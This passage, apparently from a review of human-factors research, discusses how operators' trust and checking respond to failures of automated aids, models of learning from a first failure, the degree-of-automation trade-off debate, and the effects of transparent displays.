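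Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for one wrong one. The figure is approximate because participants gave their last rating before the second failure after only 15. Manzey and colleagues also point out that Lee and Moray observed in 1992 that a single failure reduced trust considerably. The imbalance need not be irrational, because a very reliable aid is expected to succeed, so a failure provides much more information than another success.

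Although trust returned to its old level, checking did not. *Misuse of automation*, the conference version of the work by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that checking did not change reliably from block to block and that the gap between the two groups did not narrow. A supervisor who used a trust questionnaire to schedule further training would therefore have called these participants back too early.

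In the group's first experiment, nobody experienced an early failure. Over three blocks with a reliable aid, participants opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as learning to check efficiently, which seems fair, so a fall in the total number of readings opened is poor evidence of complacency. The essential checks suffered only where they took more work. Participants completed 97.6% of them when two readings were enough, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it reacted.

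### Two ways to learn from a failure

Two simple models of learning differ on why one failure should have so much effect. Both describe an operator who watches an aid handle 200 trials correctly and then sees it fail once.

The first operator keeps a running estimate of the failure rate, and begins by regarding every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After f failures in n trials, the estimate is

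(f + 1) / (n + 2)

With no failures, this is Laplace's rule, used earlier for an operator deciding when to stop checking. After 200 correct trials the estimate is 1/202, or 0.5%. Seeing the aid fail only doubles it, to 2/203, or 1.0%.

The second operator considers only two possibilities, that the aid never fails or that it fails on 1% of trials, and initially thinks them equally likely. An aid with a 1% failure rate has a 13.4% chance (0.99 to the power 200) of completing 200 trials without a failure, while a perfect aid is certain to do so. After 200 trials without a failure, the operator uses Bayes' rule to put the probability that the aid is imperfect at 0.134/1.134, or 11.8%. The expected failure rate is then 11.8% of 1%, or 0.12%. A single failure rules out the perfect aid and raises the expected rate to 1%, about eight times its previous value.

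The second account better fits a sharp first-failure effect. It also gives a precise meaning to the suggestion by Wickens and colleagues that a first failure changes the operator's state of mind qualitatively. On this account, the first failure eliminates a belief, while later failures can only adjust a numerical estimate.

But a sharp change in behavior does not prove that beliefs changed sharply. Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each look and 150 points for each missed failure, so that looking is worthwhile if the chance of a failure is above 0.67%. The first operator's estimate rises from 0.5% to 1.0%, which crosses that threshold. Neither operator checks just before the failure and both check just after it, so anyone who records only whether they check around that time could not tell them apart.

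The models make different predictions about what happens next:

| What the operator has seen | First operator's estimate | Second operator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 correct trials | 0.50% | 0.12% |
| Then one failure | 0.99% | 1% |
| Then another failure at once | 1.47% | 1% |
| One failure, then 200 more correct trials | 0.50% | 1% |

The first operator should become more careful with each further failure and relax again as the aid runs smoothly, while the second learns everything from the first failure and never forgets it. A failure roughly doubles the first operator's estimate of how likely the aid is to fail, regardless of the length of the clean run before it, unless that run was very short. For the second operator, a failure after 20 correct trials about doubles the estimate, but one after 500 raises it about 150-fold. An experimenter could therefore test which operator people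 resemble by varying the length of the clean run, including at least three failures, and asking people how likely they think a failure is.

The existing data partly support each model. In Bahner's experiment, people who had met one missed alarm overlooked the next about as often as people who had met three, so the later failures seem to have added little. That favours the second model, unless the miss rate in that task can't go below roughly 20%. Steady checking over 20 correct diagnoses also favours it, though less strongly, because opening a reading took only a click and an operator who fits the first model might still have found it worthwhile. The trust ratings seem to fit the first model better. Trust recovered while the aid ran smoothly and fell again at the second failure, when an operator who fits the second model would have had nothing left to learn.

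The warnings given to the Berlin participants are hard to reconcile with the second model. All of them had heard that the aid was imperfect, so anyone who fully believed this had ruled out a perfect aid before starting and should have learned nothing from the first failure. Either many participants did not quite believe the warning, or experiencing a failure affects people in some way beyond changing an estimate.

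A third model, the delta rule, may describe judgments of reliability better than either. In this model, the operator's estimated failure rate moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest outcome. If the fraction is 5%, the estimate is near zero after a long run without failures. One failure raises it to 5%, and it falls to 1.8% after 20 correct trials and 0.2% after 60. This resembles the sharp drop and slow recovery of trust. Researchers fitted several models to 240 people's judgments of an aid's reliability in a maritime classification task. The best fit was a version of the delta rule in which the fraction depends on how changeable the aid seems. However, people differed a good deal in how they learned, so some trainees may behave like the second operator even if the average person does not.

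### Distrust and disuse

One objection to failure training is that trainees who have seen the aid make mistakes might reject its good advice or stop using it, and so lose the benefit of a reliable aid.

How serious this would be depends on how often the aid errs. Let w be the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, d the share of correct diagnoses that trained operators reject because of their training, and M how many times worse it is to follow a wrong diagnosis than to reject a correct one. Taking the 16-point reduction from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues at face value, the training pays if

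0.16 × w × M > d × (1 − w)

If the aid is wrong once in 200 diagnoses, and rejecting a correct diagnosis is as bad as following a wrong one, the training does net harm once operators reject more than about one in 1,240 correct diagnoses. If following a wrong diagnosis is 100 times worse, they could reject up to 8% of correct diagnoses before the training did net harm. The objection is therefore strong for a shopping assistant but fairly weak for a reactor.

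The experiments suggest that this training has limited drawbacks. People who had met the early wrong diagnosis opened more of the necessary readings but did not take measurably longer to decide whether to accept the aid's diagnosis. In the experiment with a week's delay, the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test, so lasting distrust does not seem to be the usual result.

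Preparing operators for missed alarms may add more to their workload. Participants who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings during quiet periods, which could take time from other work. Bahner and colleagues gave their participants two side tasks but did not report whether the extra checking hurt performance on these. The best reason for optimism so far is that the participants who opened 19 readings a minute did so while managing the rest of the job.

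Failures are also much more frequent in training than in real use. An aid that misses two faults in ten is far less reliable than any a plant would install. Trainees who took the practice session as a fair sample would expect a failure every half hour or so and then not see one for years. Matching the real rate in training would take too long, since an aid that fails once in 1,000 uses would need about 1,000 practice trials to produce one failure. Telling trainees that the failures are staged and that real ones are much rarer may help, but it also gives them an excuse to dismiss the failures.

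### How long the lesson lasts

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the benefit of an early failure lasted through 20 correct diagnoses and about two hours. It may have faded slightly, but the evidence for this is very weak. Among people who had met the early failure, nobody followed the final wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and two people did after 20.

Wickens argues that inoculation should last because, as Hertwig and Erev's research suggests, people learn more robustly from experience than from description. But the same research also gives a reason to doubt this. If operators decide whether to check by recalling about five past occasions, a single failure among 20 successes has a 24% chance (5/21) of being among those they recall. After 200 successes, the chance is 2.5%. If operators do work this way, one staged failure would protect a new operator for days or weeks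 and then have almost no effect, and the Berlin experiment was too short to show the decline.

Operators may lose the lesson because they forget the failure over time, or because they see the aid work well and conclude that the failure no longer matters. The experiment with a week's delay involved forgetting but hardly any of the second process, because its participants did not use the aid between training and the test. A real operator would spend that week watching the aid succeed. An experimenter could separate the two processes by training everyone identically and testing them three months later, after some had used the aid daily and others not at all. If only the daily users had relaxed, an occasional staged failure during normal work would probably do more good than longer initial training.

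Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months and years in real work, while a laboratory study has to produce them within hours. Their participants also knew they were in an experiment and had been explicitly told to check every diagnosis, two conditions that few plants can count on.

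## More capable aids and the cost of their failures

Instead of training operators for failures, a designer could give the aid less to do. Many researchers believe that operators handle a failure worse if the aid had been doing more of the work, which would be a reason to prefer a less capable aid. A capable aid's failures might also be more surprising, because an operator with little left to do may miss the small signs that something is going wrong.

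### Stages, levels and the lumberjack

Researchers rank aids by their degree of automation, which combines two scales. One is the stage of the work that the aid takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, or carrying it out. In a hospital, an aid might draw a doctor's attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver a drug through an automated pump. The other scale is how much of the work within a stage the aid does for the operator. In Wickens's example, an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions can inform them by showing all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one, and can advise them by listing several manoeuvres or ordering a climb.

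Other things being equal, an aid has a higher degree of automation if it works at a later stage or leaves less to the operator. This definition only ranks aids, and it can't rank every pair. For example, it doesn't determine whether an aid that diagnoses patients without consulting anyone is more automated than one that tentatively suggests a treatment.

A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while the aid works, but make performance worse when it fails. Wickens calls this expected trade-off the lumberjack analogy, because a higher tree falls harder.

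One proposed reason is that operators lose situation awareness. When an aid chooses the actions, operators look at the process less and remember less about the state of the process, since people remember best what they produce themselves. An aid that recommends actions also has more ways to be wrong. A recommendation to operate can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right, because the aid may weigh unnecessary surgery against an untreated illness differently than the doctor or patient would.

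### Eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A later paper co-written by Wickens gives the number as 16, the number that had data on routine performance.

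Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so for each one the team ranked the aids by degree of automation and then ranked the results, counting results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every step goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

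| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance by hand after the aid breaks down | 9 | −.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

All four averages have the predicted sign, but the evidence on failures is fairly thin. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five showed worse performance with higher automation, one showed the opposite, and three showed almost no relationship. Counting nonsignificant differences as ties may also have hidden real effects in small experiments.

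The team's most influential result concerns the boundary between aids that analyse information and aids that choose actions. Across the six experiments that spanned this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown averaged −.90, which suggests that designers should keep operators involved in choosing actions. However, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. Their correlations of −.82 and −1 account for the whole average, so it is weak support for a general design rule.

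The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about wrong advice, because its failure measure covers only cases in which the aid stopped working and people took over by hand. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often regardless of how much of the repair the aid handled. The meta-analysts also did not compare first failures with later ones. They looked for experiments that had exposed people to a failure during training and found none among the 18.

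### Is loss of awareness the link?

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions, such as how high one aircraft is relative to another. In the meta-analysis, awareness fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two. In his talk, Wickens calls the effect weak and warns that a correlation between awareness and failure handling does not show that one causes the other.

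The team's measure of awareness further weakens the causal claim. They counted some operator errors as evidence of lost awareness, including following wrong advice and failing to act when the aid gave no alert. These errors are poor responses to a failing aid, so they can't also explain why people respond poorly. One of the two Berlin experiments also found the strongest possible link between more capable aids and worse performance after a breakdown, a correlation of −1, with no change in awareness. Awareness may still matter, but the evidence for the trade-off is better than the evidence that loss of awareness explains it.

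### A robotic arm with the wrong coordinates

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) examined performance during routine operation and during failures in a simulation of the robotic arms that astronauts use. The operator moves the arm around obstacles with joysticks, using camera views that show the scene from awkward angles. The 36 participants worked by hand, with an orange line that marked the recommended path, or with an autopilot that followed the line.

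Participants had several hours of practice and then six trials in which the guidance was perfect. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong, so the orange line led into a table and the autopilot steered the arm along it. People working by hand received the same wrong coordinates. A warning that normally sounded near obstacles also failed.

The autopilot produced the best routine performance, but its users handled the failure worst. The orange line also improved routine performance, and when it failed, its users did hardly worse than people working by hand. This supports the lumberjack claim for a first failure. Everyone met the failure after the same number of perfect trials, so the order of events cannot explain the difference. If the groups were equal, each condition had only about a dozen people. Nobody met a second failure, so the experiment does not show whether the autopilot's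 disadvantage would have shrunk with experience.

Part of that disadvantage may also have had nothing to do with the operator's state of mind. An aid that acts can do more damage even if its operator is just as alert. When the line is wrong, the autopilot drives the arm into the table unless the person intervenes, whereas under manual control the arm hits the table only if the person steers it there.

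The same research programme produced software that predicts how well operators will handle such failures. One tool uses the N-SEEV model of noticing to estimate how much less people look at the relevant displays when the arm moves smoothly and they expect no errors. Its predictions correlated at .97 with the results of the robotic-arm experiment. Another tool, S-PRINT, predicted how long people would take to detect and repair faults in AutoCAMS while also operating the arm, both with the diagnostic aid and when it unexpectedly gave no advice. Its predictions correlated with the results at .99 for detection time and .88 for repair time.

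These figures are less impressive than they look. The .97 rests on three conditions. Any model that ranks three conditions correctly will achieve a correlation of at least .5, and one of .97 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The S-PRINT figures rest on four conditions, and correlations that strong would arise by chance 1% of the time for detection and 12% for repair. People had the aid in two of those conditions and had lost it in the other two, so a model could achieve much of the correlation just by predicting that losing the aid slows people down. A high correlation also doesn't mean the predicted times are accurate, since a model whose predictions were all twice the actual times would still correlate perfectly.

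### The cost of failures that people have met before

The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues suggests that higher automation is still harmful when operators know that the aid can fail, so surprise does not seem to be the only cause of the harm. The resolving aid and the simpler highlighting aid each missed six of 30 conflicts, for a reliability of 80%.

People with the resolving aid took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed, a moderate difference (d = 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation).

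Failures came about once every 15 minutes, and an alarm alerted participants to any they missed, so everyone had ample opportunity to learn that the aid was imperfect. At least five of the six failures were therefore gray swans. Griffiths and colleagues did not report the first failure separately, so it may have contributed more than its share of the delay. But for it to account for the whole difference, people would have had to be more than a minute slower on it.

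The group with the highlighting aid had also resolved the other conflicts by hand, so they had more practice during the experiment. They made more false alarms too, which may mean they were more ready to intervene. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not test whether it explained the delay.

Participants reported their workload, fatigue and trust in the aid every three minutes. They resolved fewer of the conflicts that the aid missed when they reported more workload or fatigue than was usual for them, and more when they reported more trust than usual. This doesn't fit well with the idea that rising trust makes people stop watching, although people may also have trusted the aid more once they had learned to predict its mistakes. An earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses, so neither pattern is reliable yet.

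The lumberjack claim did not hold for a first failure in the same simulation. In the single-failure experiment by Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, people missed the highlighting aid's failure far more often, probably because a pair without a highlight looked safe. Degree of automation is therefore a poor guide to how much a first failure will harm performance unless the designer also considers what operators infer when the aid gives no signal.

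A designer who is choosing between two aids has to weigh frequent small gains against rare large losses. Let p be the chance that either aid fails, g the extra benefit of the more capable aid each time it works, and h the extra loss each time it fails. The more capable aid is the better choice if

(1 − p) × g > p × h

If the aids fail once in five uses, the extra loss can be up to four times the extra benefit. If they fail once in 200 uses, it can be up to 199 times. Surprise may also raise h as failures become rarer, but the harm it can add by making people miss failures is limited. If operators miss a quarter of the failures they half expect, surprise can at most quadruple that share, while a large improvement in reliability can make failures 40 times rarer. The objection to capable aids is strongest when a single missed failure would be catastrophic.

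### Eight crews in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested non-students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They argue that these four experiments show little sign of the predicted effects, so the findings should not guide the design of complex systems.

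They also report that practitioners find the idea of automation levels unhelpful. Several airlines dropped rigid definitions of the levels because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that do not form a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

Their criticism of the meta-analysis is fair, but the four experiments are weak evidence against the trade-off. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's own table, only one of them measured how people performed after the aid broke down. In that one, 20 experienced air traffic controllers did slightly better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .14). Two of the others had only a handful of people in each condition. The trade-off was therefore still mostly untested in professionals.

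Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack claim in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of professional operators followed procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. More automation had no significant effect on the crews' response time, task performance or workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

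Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The valve had failed but the computer support had not, so the support may simply have helped the crews manage a fault. The study did not measure routine performance. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. To measure awareness, the researchers asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Finally, the operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think the researchers gave these reports too little weight.

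Other specialists have since disagreed about these points. One critic accepts the stuck valve as a realistic automation failure, because real automation often stops coping when the equipment beneath it fails. That seems right, since the crew lost the automation's help whatever the cause. The same critic adds that a stuck valve could hardly have surprised crews after the first scenario, an objection that matters most for black swans. The first part of each scenario also gave the crew a chance to see the faulty valve before it became dangerous. The study therefore mainly tested failures that operators had already met, and it might have found no trade-off even if higher automation makes a first failure much worse.

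Jamieson and Skraaning have answered several of the objections. They reanalysed the results with data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this analysis, its chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, at 94%. They also say that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some closed off the valve late and others never did. They note that the meta-analysis had itself accepted very indirect measures of awareness. They argue that if the trade-off appears only under certain conditions, its supporters should say so instead of presenting it as a general rule.

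The larger analysis makes a strong effect in this simulator less likely, but a high p-value is not direct evidence of no effect. One commentator recommends Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". These would show whether the nuclear results support there being no trade-off or are inconclusive. The same commentator agrees with Wickens about the operators' reports, because experts often know when a system would overload them, even if they coped during the study.

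In a typical experiment the aid fails at random, so people can learn how often it fails but not when. Professionals learn which conditions an aid handles badly and can prepare to take over. They may therefore cope better than students with failures that arise from familiar conditions, but no better with a failure that nobody foresaw. Researchers in both camps have noticed this difference between laboratories and real workplaces, which may explain part of the conflict. Accident reports show experienced crews losing track of automation, but they cannot show how often this happens, because nobody writes a report when a crew notices in time. Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for real work.

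### Showing what the aid is doing

Lowering the degree of automation reduces its benefit in routine use. Wickens hopes that transparency, which helps operators see what an aid is doing and why, can make failures less harmful without reducing that benefit.

The side view that reduced the effect of the first wrong recommendation in Trapsilawati's air traffic experiment also slightly improved routine performance, and controllers who had it answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Since the aid recommended actions, the result suggests that a designer can reduce the effect of a first failure without removing the aid's more advanced functions. Wickens notes that the experiment did not include a failure of the simpler conflict-detection aid, so it can't show whether the side view reduced the effect to what a failure of that aid would cause.

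The broader evidence is less settled than the count of 12 successes in 15 studies that Wickens gave in his other talk. His slide credits a 2022 review but does not list the studies or define success, and a count like this gives a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) later combined results on the same subject formally, and other researchers cite it as evidence that transparency can help people recover from failures. But this does not confirm the count of 12 out of 15, which is best treated as provisional.

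Rajabiyazdi reached a more cautious conclusion from a meta-analysis of ten studies, which did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Both findings can be true. If an aid is usually right, a display that helps only when the aid is wrong will have little effect on average performance, however valuable the display is during a failure.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people verified the aid's advice less when the aid was more transparent, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers counted the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time, but it could be a drawback if wrong advice comes with an equally plausible explanation. Raw data are safer in this respect because operators can compare them with the advice, as the controllers could with the side view.

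A display that takes effort to read may help only some operators. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved people's use of an aid only if they scored higher on an attention-related ability. In another experiment, people had a higher workload and understood the situation less well with transparent displays than with opaque ones. An operator handling an unexpected failure has little attention to spare, so designers should test a transparent display during a first failure as well as in routine work.
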